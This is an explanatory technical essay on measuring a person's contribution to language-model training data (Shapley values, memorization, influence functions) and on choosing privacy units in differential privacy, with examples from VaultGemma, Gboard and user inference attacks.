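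$N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, and a source can be one record or everything from one person. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies a certain set of axioms. These require, for example, that sources that always have the same effect get the same value, that a source that never changes anything gets zero, and that the values add up to the total.

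Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, warn that computing the Shapley value often takes exponential time. The 60 records that Alice made or that mention or show her have $2^{60}$ subsets, so an exact calculation for these records alone could take more than a quintillion training runs. Jia and colleagues developed approximations, but even a few hundred training runs of a very large model would be unaffordable.

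### One fact in three records

Suppose Alice posts that she is moving to Lisbon, Dave reposts it, and the club's minutes mention it. Let $V$ be 1 if the trained model can state the fact and 0 if it can't, and assume that any one of the three records is enough for $V$ to be 1.

Each record's leave-one-out effect is $1 - 1 = 0$, because the other two remain. A record's Shapley value is its average effect over the six orders in which the records could arrive. The first record to arrive raises $V$ from 0 to 1, and the other two change nothing. Each record comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Removing all three lowers $V$ by 1.

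| Boundary | Records removed | Change in $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Alice's post | 0 |
| Authorship | Alice's post and Dave's repost | 0 |
| Relation | The post, the repost and the passage in the minutes | 1 |

If Alice has only her own post deleted, the model can still state the fact. The Shapley values of the two remaining records rise to 1/2 each, so her credit moves to Dave and the club and the total stays the same. If Dave then deletes his repost, this also has no effect. The club's minutes now have a leave-one-out effect of 1, although their text is unchanged. Three deletion requests in a row would therefore have effects of 0, 0 and 1, with the 1 going to whichever record is deleted last.

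The leave-one-out effect correctly predicts that deleting Alice's post won't help her, but it doesn't show that she contributed nothing. The calculation keeps Dave's repost in place, even though Dave could not have repeated the post if Alice had never written it. If the club had also learned of the move from her post, all three records would trace back to her.

The Shapley value is a better measure of credit but doesn't show much about what a deletion would achieve. A value of 1/3 doesn't mean that the fact becomes a third less likely when her post is deleted. The value also depends on how one assigns records to people. If Alice, Dave and the club each have one record, each gets 1/3. Under the authorship boundary, Alice has two of the three records, so there are only two contributors and each gets 1/2. Adding the values of Alice's two records would instead give her 2/3. Measuring a person's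 causal contribution therefore still requires a rule for attributing records to people.

### Early measurements of copies and groups

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a way to score many records without a separate retraining for each. They trained 400 language models per dataset, each with about 112 million parameters and each on a random quarter of some two million documents. For every document, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not:

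$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid x \notin S]$$

where $S$ is a model's training subset and $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Researchers still use this definition, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates.

Unusual texts scored highest. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens. Reports about stock options that followed a template, with many near-copies in the data, scored about 0.04. (The models went through their data 60 times, far more often than is usual for large models, so the high scores probably overstate what a single pass would leave behind.)

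In the Lisbon example, if each record enters the training data with probability $p$, the model can always state the fact when Alice's post is present. Without her post, it fails only if both other records are missing too. On the same measure, her post therefore scores $(1-p)^2$, or about 0.56 when $p$ is a quarter. As $p$ approaches 1, the score falls to 0, which is the leave-one-out effect. The average over all values of $p$ is 1/3, which is the Shapley value. So these three measures differ only in how much of the other data they assume to be present.

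In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing whole groups of records at once. On each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the result of retraining. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot.

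They also treated each person's examples as a group. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. Counting Alice's records would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

These were simple classifiers, for which the assumptions behind influence functions hold. Koh and colleagues showed mathematically that the underestimate can still be large when a group consists of copies of one item and little similar data would remain after its removal. For measurements such as the error on a test item, the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. In the Lisbon example, that sum is 0 + 0 + 0, while the true effect of removing the group is 1.

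### Predicted effects and actual retraining in language models

Ilyas and Engstrom achieved the best recent match between prediction and retraining. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and removed random sets of 1% of the examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 with their method and 0.25 with older ones. Accuracy fell when they removed up to 20% of the data.

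This is impressive, but random removal hardly tests how the method handles copies. A random 1% has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three records about Lisbon. A request from Alice would remove records precisely because they resemble each other, so a good score on random subsets doesn't show that the method can predict the result of her request.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetition directly. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact, and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. They measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of the problem was that the methods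 averaged over whole documents, when only a few tokens carried the fact.

Changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate test on real facts, the model was retrained without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest. Its accuracy on those facts fell by 46%, compared with 30% before the two changes. So some of the failure with copies is fixable, but the model kept more than half of its accuracy even when the better-chosen documents were removed.

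Finding every record that states a fact may not be enough either. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. They then trained another without any sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The first model had learned roughly 660 facts, and the second lost only 261 of them. It may have guessed some of the others from general patterns, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues had already found in *Rewriting History* (2025) that editing the documents that matched a fact did not fully account for what a model learned.

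For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues found that at most 26% of the sentences the influence methods ranked in their top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. Many mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same gap between the examples that influence an answer and those that state it, and notes that the gap narrows in larger models. A private fact about Alice is less likely to have such indirect support than a fact about a capital city. If it does, a list of the records that mention it will omit some of its causes.

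Few developers could check such predictions routinely. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in small language models, used about 5,700 GPU-hours just for validation by retraining.

### Chance in training

Because training involves chance, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and defines a record's influence as a change in that distribution. A record can have influence without changing the average result, for instance by making the results of different runs more alike. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on this kind of change in the distribution.

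Suppose that 11% of training runs with Alice's post produce a model that gives out her address, compared with 10% of runs without it. She would learn almost nothing from retraining once. A developer would need roughly 15,000 runs with the post and another 15,000 without it to distinguish the two rates with the usual statistical confidence.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. A single retraining then shows exactly what the post did to this particular model. That is arguably what Alice wants to know, since people will use the released model, not the average of all possible ones. The answer may differ for the next model, even if the company trains it on the same data.

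Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these effects in a real training recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. For each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, they flipped a coin to choose which one to insert, then compared the result with the original run, whose data was otherwise the same. In the main analysis of 4,832 pairs, training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

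The effect is clear on average, but it rarely identifies a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test caught only 3.8% of those inserted. The test worked nearly as well when the comparison run used a different data order, so chance was a smaller obstacle than one might expect. However, both runs started from the same partly trained model, and runs with different starting weights might differ more. Most of the difficulty came from the other inserted documents. Scientific papers the model had never seen gained more from the insertion of similar papers than an inserted paper gained from its own inclusion.

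### Effects too small to measure

One could object that if nobody can detect Alice's post in the model, she has made no contribution worth removing. The objection is reasonable for the model's general abilities. Her 40 posts surely have almost no effect on its grammar, and she would gain nothing from having that effect removed.

But whether a contribution is too small to measure depends partly on the test. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they detected 52% of the inserted posts at the same rate of false alarms. This required a comparison model that no outsider would have, though a developer could train one.

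Small effects also add up. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, and Alice has 40 posts. Her posts may also affect the model's predictions for text other than the posts themselves. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) describes a test for whether a model has trained on a person's writing. The test uses only documents outside the training data, because training on some of a person's documents can change the model's predictions for the others.

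Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The test detected 6% of papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though these rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. On this measure, each copy of Alice's news about Lisbon would strengthen the trace, and deleting one would weaken it slightly. The worked example gives 0 instead because $V$ records only whether the model can state the fact.

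Small effects add up, but this supports a collective claim, such as payment to everyone whose writing trained the model, better than it supports one person's erasure. The model learned English from all the posts together, but it doesn't follow that any one author can change much by withdrawing. Rare facts are a better reason to take individual requests seriously. Zhang and colleagues found the largest effects for unusual texts without near-copies, and an address that appears in only one post may well be of this kind. Deleting that post before training could be all that Alice needs.

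## The privacy unit in differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance how much difference Alice's post can make to a model, rather than measuring that difference. The limit holds for every possible dataset and every possible unit, however unusual. One strange document could have a much larger effect than the 2.2% average that Banaei and colleagues measured, but a DP limit would apply to that document too.

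If ε = 2, the limit allows one unit to make an outcome up to about 7.4 times as likely ($e^2$), but most units probably change almost nothing. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating artificial data with DP, explains that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. Real attackers rarely know that much. To see how much a model leaks in practice, developers can plant invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and try to detect them. This gives a lower limit on ε. The guide also notes that two training runs with the same ε can leak different amounts, depending on settings such as the batch size.

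The definition of adjacent datasets determines whose effect on the model is limited by differential privacy. The developer has to choose the privacy unit and decide how adjacent datasets may differ in that unit.

### Adding, removing or replacing a unit

Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset contains the unit and the other lacks it. Under replacement adjacency, both datasets contain the same number of units, but the content of one unit differs. Zero-out adjacency replaces the unit with a blank and, for a given ε, gives protection comparable to add-or-remove adjacency.

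*Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, notes that the replacement definition protects what a record contains, while the add-or-remove definition also protects whether the record is in the data at all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the replacement definition *bounded differential privacy* and points out that it permits publishing the exact size of the dataset. Someone who knows that 999 other residents took part in a survey and reads that it had 1,000 participants can work out that Alice took part, though her answers remain protected.

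In other respects replacement is the stronger version. Swapping Alice's post for another is the same as removing one post and adding one. Under an add-or-remove guarantee with δ = 0, each step can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the swap can change it by up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.22 for a swap and 1.105 for a single step. For ε = 2, it is about 55 for a swap and 7.4 for a single step. Two developers can therefore publish the same ε for the same unit but offer very different protection, if one uses replacement and the other uses add-or-remove.

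### From one token to a whole organisation

In the table below, an observer is anyone who has the finished model, and the last column assumes a small ε.

| Unit | Adjacent datasets differ in | What an observer can hardly tell |
|---|---|---|
| Token or attribute | One token of a text, or one field of a record | Whether a post has "Lisbon" or "Madrid" in one particular place |
| Fixed-length sequence | One stretch of, say, 1,024 tokens | Whether training included that stretch |
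| Document | One post, email or article | Whether training included a given post |
| User per day | Everything one user contributed on one day | What Alice posted on 3 May, or whether she posted at all that day |
| Device | Everything from one phone or computer | Whether Alice's phone contributed anything |
| User | Everything from one account | Whether Alice's account contributed anything |
| Household | Everything from the people at one address | Whether Alice and Erin's flat contributed anything |
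| Organisation | Everything from one club, company or hospital | Whether the club contributed anything |

In databases, the unit is often a single transaction or row, which NIST calls *event-level privacy*. Other units fall between a single event and a whole user, such as one that hides whether a user ever visited a certain website, regardless of how often. At the far end, a definition called free lunch privacy treats any two datasets as adjacent, even if they have nothing in common. It would hide everything about Alice, but also the regularity about her town and everything else worth learning, so the results are nearly useless.

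OpenDP, a project that develops DP software, lists users and persons as separate privacy units in *The Local Model* because a user is usually, but not always, one person. Somebody with two accounts, for example, counts as two users. Ponomareva and colleagues write that developers essentially never achieve true person-level privacy, since they would need stable identifiers for every real person associated with every record.

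The mathematics of DP does not determine whose record is whose. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a database system that it says works with any choice of unit. A special column identifies the owner of each row, and the owner can be a user, a device, an organisation or the row itself. But each row must have exactly one owner, so Bob's photo would have to count as either Bob's or Alice's. Other definitions allow several owners.

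Suppose ten of Alice's posts, from ten different days, mention her asthma. She wrote six of them on her phone and four on her laptop. A developer publishes ε = 0.1 with δ = 0 but doesn't state the privacy unit.

| Unit | Mentions in the full dataset | Mentions after removing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 10 | 9 |
| User per day | 10 | 9 |
| Device (her phone) | 10 | 4 |
| User | 10 | 0 |

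In every row, the removal can change the chance that the model attributes asthma to Alice by a factor of at most 1.105. With the user as the unit, the comparison is with a model that learned nothing from her posts, which is the one she cares about. With the document as the unit, the comparison is with a model trained on nine mentions, which may have learned the fact already. (A guarantee for all ten posts together follows automatically, but it is weaker.)

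When the privacy unit is a fixed-length sequence, the order of the data affects how well the guarantee protects Alice's 40 posts as a whole. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has room for about 20 posts of 50 tokens. If the developer places her posts next to each other, they fit into two or three sequences. If the developer shuffles them among everyone else's text, they may end up in 40 sequences, each containing mostly other people's words.

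### How DP-SGD enforces the limit

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It modifies the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The program draws a batch at random, including each unit independently with a small fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each unit in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length $C$, the program clips it, which means shrinking it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
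3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the expected batch size. (One can also average first and then add proportionally less noise.)
4. It updates the weights with the result and draws the next batch.

In symbols, the program replaces the ordinary gradient $g_t$ with

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

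where $g_i$ is the gradient of unit $i$, $B$ the expected batch size and $\mathcal{N}$ normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for each weight. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one unit changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is large enough to blur a change of that size. The random draw helps too, because an observer doesn't know whether the unit was in the batch at all. An accounting method then adds up the privacy loss over all steps to obtain ε for a chosen δ. More noise reduces ε, and more steps increase it.

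*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model with a billion parameters, gives realistic values. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and σ = 0.61. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would make about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. The noise across all billion weights has a total length of about 19,000 $C$, while a single sequence contributes at most $C$. If the contributions of all 518,000 sequences pointed in the same direction, their sum would have a length of 518,000 $C$. The model can therefore learn patterns that many sequences share despite the noise, but mostly not details found in only one.

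Differential privacy protects whatever the training program samples and clips as one item. If the program clips the gradient of each post, the privacy unit is the post. To make Alice's account the unit, the program has to limit the combined effect of all her posts.

This makes it easy to change the unit by accident. To save computing time, developers often pack several short documents into one sequence, or split a long one. If Alice writes an article of 3,000 tokens and the developer cuts the data into sequences of 1,024, the article ends up in at least three units. Ponomareva and colleagues advise against packing when developers fine-tune a model with standard DP software, unless they adjust the calculation.

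Clipping also fails if one record can affect another record's gradient. Some models send each token to one of several specialised sub-networks, and some of these models cap the number of tokens a sub-network accepts per batch. Alice's post could then take places that Bob's would otherwise have had, which would change the gradient of his post in a way that clipping her gradient doesn't limit.

Another common fault is to calculate ε as if each batch were an independent random draw, when the program shuffles the data and works through them in fixed-size batches. According to the guide, the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one.

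### VaultGemma, Gboard and other published choices

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy (DP) from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under zero-out adjacency. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after sampling and packing. When Google released it in 2025, VaultGemma was the largest language model with public weights trained entirely with DP.

To test for memorisation, the developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas all of Google's comparable models without DP had memorised some text. This is good evidence that the model rarely reproduces its training data word for word. But the test wouldn't detect a model that had learned about Alice's asthma from ten posts and expressed it in new words.

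The report barely covers repeated material. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times each. If this produced identical sequences, the guarantee treats them as separate units. The same must be true of sequences that state one fact in different words, since the definition doesn't depend on meaning. Alice's post about Lisbon, Dave's repost and the club's minutes would probably fall into three different sequences, and the published ε doesn't limit their combined effect.

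The report's introduction describes DP less carefully, as letting a model learn without being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data". The guarantee covers neither unit, because a document can extend over several sequences and a user's posts can appear in thousands.

VaultGemma's privacy protection reduces its performance to roughly that of non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The low score is probably a result of the privacy protection, because an obscure historical date and Alice's address both occur in few sequences, and DP-SGD cannot learn one while suppressing the other. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related drawback,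 hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as facts.

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, uses a much larger unit. Its models, which are far smaller than VaultGemma, are trained through federated learning, which keeps the data on people's devices. Each phone trains a copy of the model on what its user has typed, clips the resulting change and sends it to a server, which combines the changes from many phones and adds noise. Google describes the guarantee as user-level, but Ponomareva and colleagues say in a footnote that it is technically device-level, because it treats each device as a user. If Alice types on a phone and a tablet, she counts as two units.

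(Gboard can't draw phones at random, because a phone is available only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network. It therefore uses a relative of DP-SGD called DP-FTRL, which coordinates the noise between rounds and doesn't depend on random draws.)

The Gboard unit suits the data well because a phone keeps its user's typing together, so nobody has to search a large collection for one person's words. Ponomareva and colleagues cite Google's work on keyboards as evidence that small language models can remain useful with ε below 10, and even with ε of 1 or less. They consider such low values impractical at present for large models trained on text or images. Their judgment assumes that the unit is a user, or a record from someone who contributed only one, so VaultGemma's ε of 2 does not contradict it.

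One of the newer deployments in the 2026 journal version of the guide is Google's Recorder app for Android, which uses a language model to label transcripts of recordings. The model runs inside protected hardware that even the server's operator can't inspect, and only a noisy count of the labels leaves it. DP here protects the counts rather than the model's training.

Apple chose a privacy unit that restarts every day. Its QuickType keyboard discovers new words with ε = 16 per user per day, according to a list of deployments kept by the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted. Taken literally, this allows one day's typing to make an outcome up to 8.9 million times as likely ($e^{16}$). Each device adds noise before sending anything, so the guarantee applies even against Apple, which is much harder to achieve than protection against people who see only the final statistics. Even so, the number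 alone seems to offer users little reassurance.

Facebook chose a smaller unit for a dataset about shared web addresses. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, the dataset protects single actions, such as one user viewing one post, because protecting whole users would have required significantly more noise. That may be a sensible compromise for research on popular links, but it protects somebody who visits the same unusual page every day less.

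Such choices are often difficult to compare. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varied more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclosed too little about their settings. The study supports a public register of these settings.

### Current advice on choosing a unit

The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), written for NIST, suggests that the unit often matters more for real-world privacy than ε does. It recommends starting with the user as the unit and then testing whether that choice covers the harms people might suffer. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version under the same title in March 2025.

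One can test a privacy unit by writing down two hypotheses that an attacker would like to tell apart and checking whether the corresponding datasets are adjacent. In the draft's example, a café sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, DP hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611. It does not stop an attacker from learning whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those datasets differ by far more than one purchase. If the unit is the customer, those same datasets are adjacent.

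Now suppose the attacker wants to know Alice's address, which appears only in the club's minutes. The two datasets differ in the minutes, so they are adjacent whether the unit is a document or everything from the club's account. A DP guarantee limits the effect of every unit, including the club's, so it doesn't matter that Alice didn't write the minutes. Under Meta's account rule, by contrast, her objection would leave them in the training data. For DP, the number of units that contain a fact matters more than who owns those units.

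The draft expresses scepticism about limits that reset each day or month. A daily limit can hide what somebody did on one day but not a habit. Similarly, protecting individual taxi trips may not hide where a regular passenger lives, and protecting individual smart meter readings may not hide a trend in electricity use.

It also warns against comparing values of ε calculated for different δ. The same procedure can have ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first guarantee looks more private only because its δ is far too large.

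Ponomareva and colleagues likewise recommend using the user or something larger as the privacy unit. They think a single record is usually not a very meaningful unit in practice. They regard ε ≤ 1 as strong protection, ε ≤ 10 as reasonable, and anything higher as close to meaningless unless other evidence supports it. VaultGemma's ε would be "reasonable" on this scale, but the scale doesn't apply directly because VaultGemma's unit is a sequence.

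A larger unit isn't always feasible. DP fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A company can easily have that many users, but there may not be that many hospitals willing to contribute records. If a developer must use a smaller unit, the guide says to document the compromise and publish it with the result. Some methods also let a developer state two guarantees at once, such as a strong one for each record and a weaker one for each user. Publishing both seems better than publishing only the stronger one.

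### Brown and colleagues on secrets without boundaries

All this advice assumes that some unit fits the information people want to protect. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) deny this for language in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information solely in appropriate contexts and to appropriate people.
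2. DP limits the effect of one unit of data, so it gives a secret its full protection only if the secret lies within one unit.
3. Secrets in language have no fixed boundaries. People express them in many ways, hint at them and pass them on.
4. No workable choice of unit solves this problem.
5. Training with DP is therefore not enough to make a language model preserve privacy.

The second premise follows from the definition of differential privacy. The paper's example for the third is a woman who texts a friend about her divorce. The friend replies with a question about custody and later messages somebody else about the divorce. Deleting everything the woman wrote leaves two messages that reveal the divorce, and a program would struggle to recognise that the custody question does so.

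They support the fourth premise by going through the possible units. A single word or sentence is too small to contain most secrets. Protecting all of one user's messages leaves out what the friend wrote. Protecting whole conversations covers the friend's reply but not his later message. A developer could instead protect groups of users, but the guarantee weakens as the group grows, and a secret doesn't become less sensitive because more people know it. For example, over 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, and kept the investigation confidential for more than a year. The ideal unit would be the secret itself, but the developer would then have to identify every secret and everything that refers to it, which DP was supposed to make unnecessary.

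One of their examples is less damaging to DP than it looks. An employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. If the number appears only in his emails, a guarantee with the user as its unit covers it, just as it covers Alice's address in the club's minutes, even though his wife contributed no data and so could not have protected herself by withholding any. The divorce and the Panama Papers are better examples because the secret is spread over several people's messages.

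The first premise is the most open to dispute. People remember secrets and keep them by judging when to speak. A training method that only limits what a model learns can hardly meet that standard. Brown and colleagues' proposal to train only on text explicitly intended for the public has a similar difficulty. Dave may intend a post for everyone even though it reveals something Alice told him in confidence. Somebody would have to recognise the secret to exclude the post, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that separating out such data remains hard.

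They also concede that, for an individual user, a model trained with DP is better than the same model trained without it. They object to treating the guarantee as a promise that people's secrets are safe. That objection seems right, and VaultGemma's introduction shows how easily a developer can promise too much, but it is a weaker reason for not using DP. The main alternative they examine, removing names and numbers from the text, has no formal guarantee and would also miss the question about custody.

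Ponomareva and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still recommend DP. They agree that protecting whole users works well for data that belongs to one person, such as a search history, but is hardly better than protecting single records if many people paste the same confidential document into a chatbot. They also consider secret-level protection unrealistic for now. However, they argue that the guarantee weakens only gradually when a fact appears in more than one unit. If five members of a family discuss a relative's illness, for example, some protection remains.

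A limited guarantee is also useful because people can check what it covers if the developer states the unit. If Alice's address appears in a single post, a per-document guarantee covers it in full. Her move to Lisbon, which appears in three records from three accounts, gets only the weaker protection for groups, whether the unit is a document or a user.

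## Protecting all of a person's records together: group privacy and user-level training

A guarantee for single records extends to several because one can remove them one at a time. Let $D_0$ be the full training data, $D_1$ the data without one of Alice's posts, and so on down to $D_k$, which lacks $k$ of them. Each dataset in this chain is adjacent to the next, so the guarantee applies at every step. If δ = 0, the limits simply multiply:

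$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_k) \in S]$$

This property is known as group privacy, and it turns ε into kε. A positive δ grows faster. Two steps of the chain give

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\bigl(e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta\bigr) + \delta$$

so the second δ picks up a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, the third a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and so on. After $k$ steps the total is

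$$\delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right) = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} \le k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

The last inequality holds because each of the $k$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) state the exact sum as a lemma in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*.

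The table shows how much a group of records can change the probability of an outcome when δ = 0.

| Records removed together | Group ε if ε = 0.1 | Factor | Group ε if ε = 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 (the move to Lisbon) | 0.3 | 1.35 | 6 | 403 |
| 10 (the posts about asthma) | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 485 million |
| 40 (all of Alice's posts) | 4 | 55 | 80 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |
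| 60 (those and the 20 by others) | 6 | 403 | 120 | 1.3 × 10⁵² |

With a record-level ε of 0.1, Alice's 40 posts still get some protection. Suppose that one training run in a million would produce a model that completes a certain prompt with her address if her posts were left out. Including them can raise that to at most 55 in a million. For all 60 records, the limit is 403 in a million. The limit is much less useful for outcomes that were already fairly likely. If the chance without her posts was 10%, the 90% chance that the model doesn't give out her address could shrink by a factor of 55, to about 1.6%, so the model could give it out in up to 98% of runs.

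With ε = 2, the guarantee is practically meaningless for a handful of records. For seven records, it allows a one-in-a-million chance to become a near certainty, because $e^{7 \times 2}$ is about 1.2 million.

A positive δ makes this worse. VaultGemma has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence, and by the formula above the total δ passes 1 at 13 sequences. At that point every training procedure satisfies the inequality, private or not, because no probability exceeds 1. Alice's 40 posts could easily end up in more than 13 sequences.

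The same ε can also protect two people very unequally. If the photo is Bob's only record, ε = 0.1 limits his effect to a factor of 1.105, compared with 55 for Alice's posts. Real datasets are far more uneven. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of emails from the energy company Enron in which the median sender had 2 emails and the most prolific had 5,049. With ε = 0.1 per email, the factor is 1.22 for the median sender and a number with 220 digits for the most prolific. People who write more have usually revealed more, so the guarantee tends to be weakest for the people a privacy breach would harm most.

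(Lawyers and philosophers use "group privacy" in a different sense, for the interests of a group as such. The residents of Alice's town might not want insurers to learn that they are often ill. Group privacy in the mathematical sense applies to any $k$ records, whether or not the people behind them have anything in common. It does little for the town, because DP deliberately lets a model learn patterns that many records share.)

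### Detecting a person without their exact records

Group privacy gives an upper limit on how much a model can leak about a person, but the model might leak far less. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested how much models leak in practice in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. In user inference, an attacker has samples of a person's writing, which need not be in the training data, and tries to find out whether a model was trained on that person's text. If the model predicts the samples better than a comparable model does, it was probably trained on text by that person.

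They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters, training it further on a smaller dataset. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen participant above a randomly chosen non-participant, so guessing would score 50%. The attack scored 88% on Enron emails, 66% on news articles (treating each website as a user), and 56% on Reddit comments. With only one email per sender, it scored 73%. A model ten times larger was no more vulnerable.

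Training with record-level DP at ε = 2 reduced the attack's score on the emails from 88.1% to 64.7%, which is still clearly better than guessing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of non-participants, the attack detected 8.8% of participants, compared with 4.4% without DP, though in such a small dataset that is probably six people instead of three. The median sender had 279 emails, so group privacy gives an ε of roughly 500, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Loosening the record-level guarantee to ε = 32 raised the score only to 67.9%. Most of the protection therefore probably came from the model learning less about everybody, since its predictions were noticeably worse at every ε.

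Both theory and experiment showed that people are easier to detect if they contribute a large share of the data or write distinctively. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same ten-token phrase into all of an artificial Reddit user's comments, the detection score rose from 56% to 65%. An unusual email signature could make Alice easier to detect in the same way. DP for each email treats each appearance of the signature as a separate detail, although the model trains on all of them.

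User inference requires some of the person's writing. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) studies entity-level inference, which tests whether a model has encountered a particular entity at all. For Alice, that could include text other people wrote about her.

### Limiting the effect of a whole user

User-level DP treats everything attributed to one user as the unit, so it doesn't need a chain of single records. Its use for language models goes back to *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* by McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017). They wanted to train models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. Every word someone types is a training example, so one user can contribute thousands. McMahan and colleagues considered group privacy but rejected it as impractical.

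Their method does the following in each round of training:

1. It draws users at random, including each one independently with the same probability.
2. For each of these users, it works out how the model would change if it trained on that user's text alone.
3. It clips each user's change to a fixed length.
4. It averages the changes, giving less weight to users with little text, and adds noise in proportion to the clipping length.

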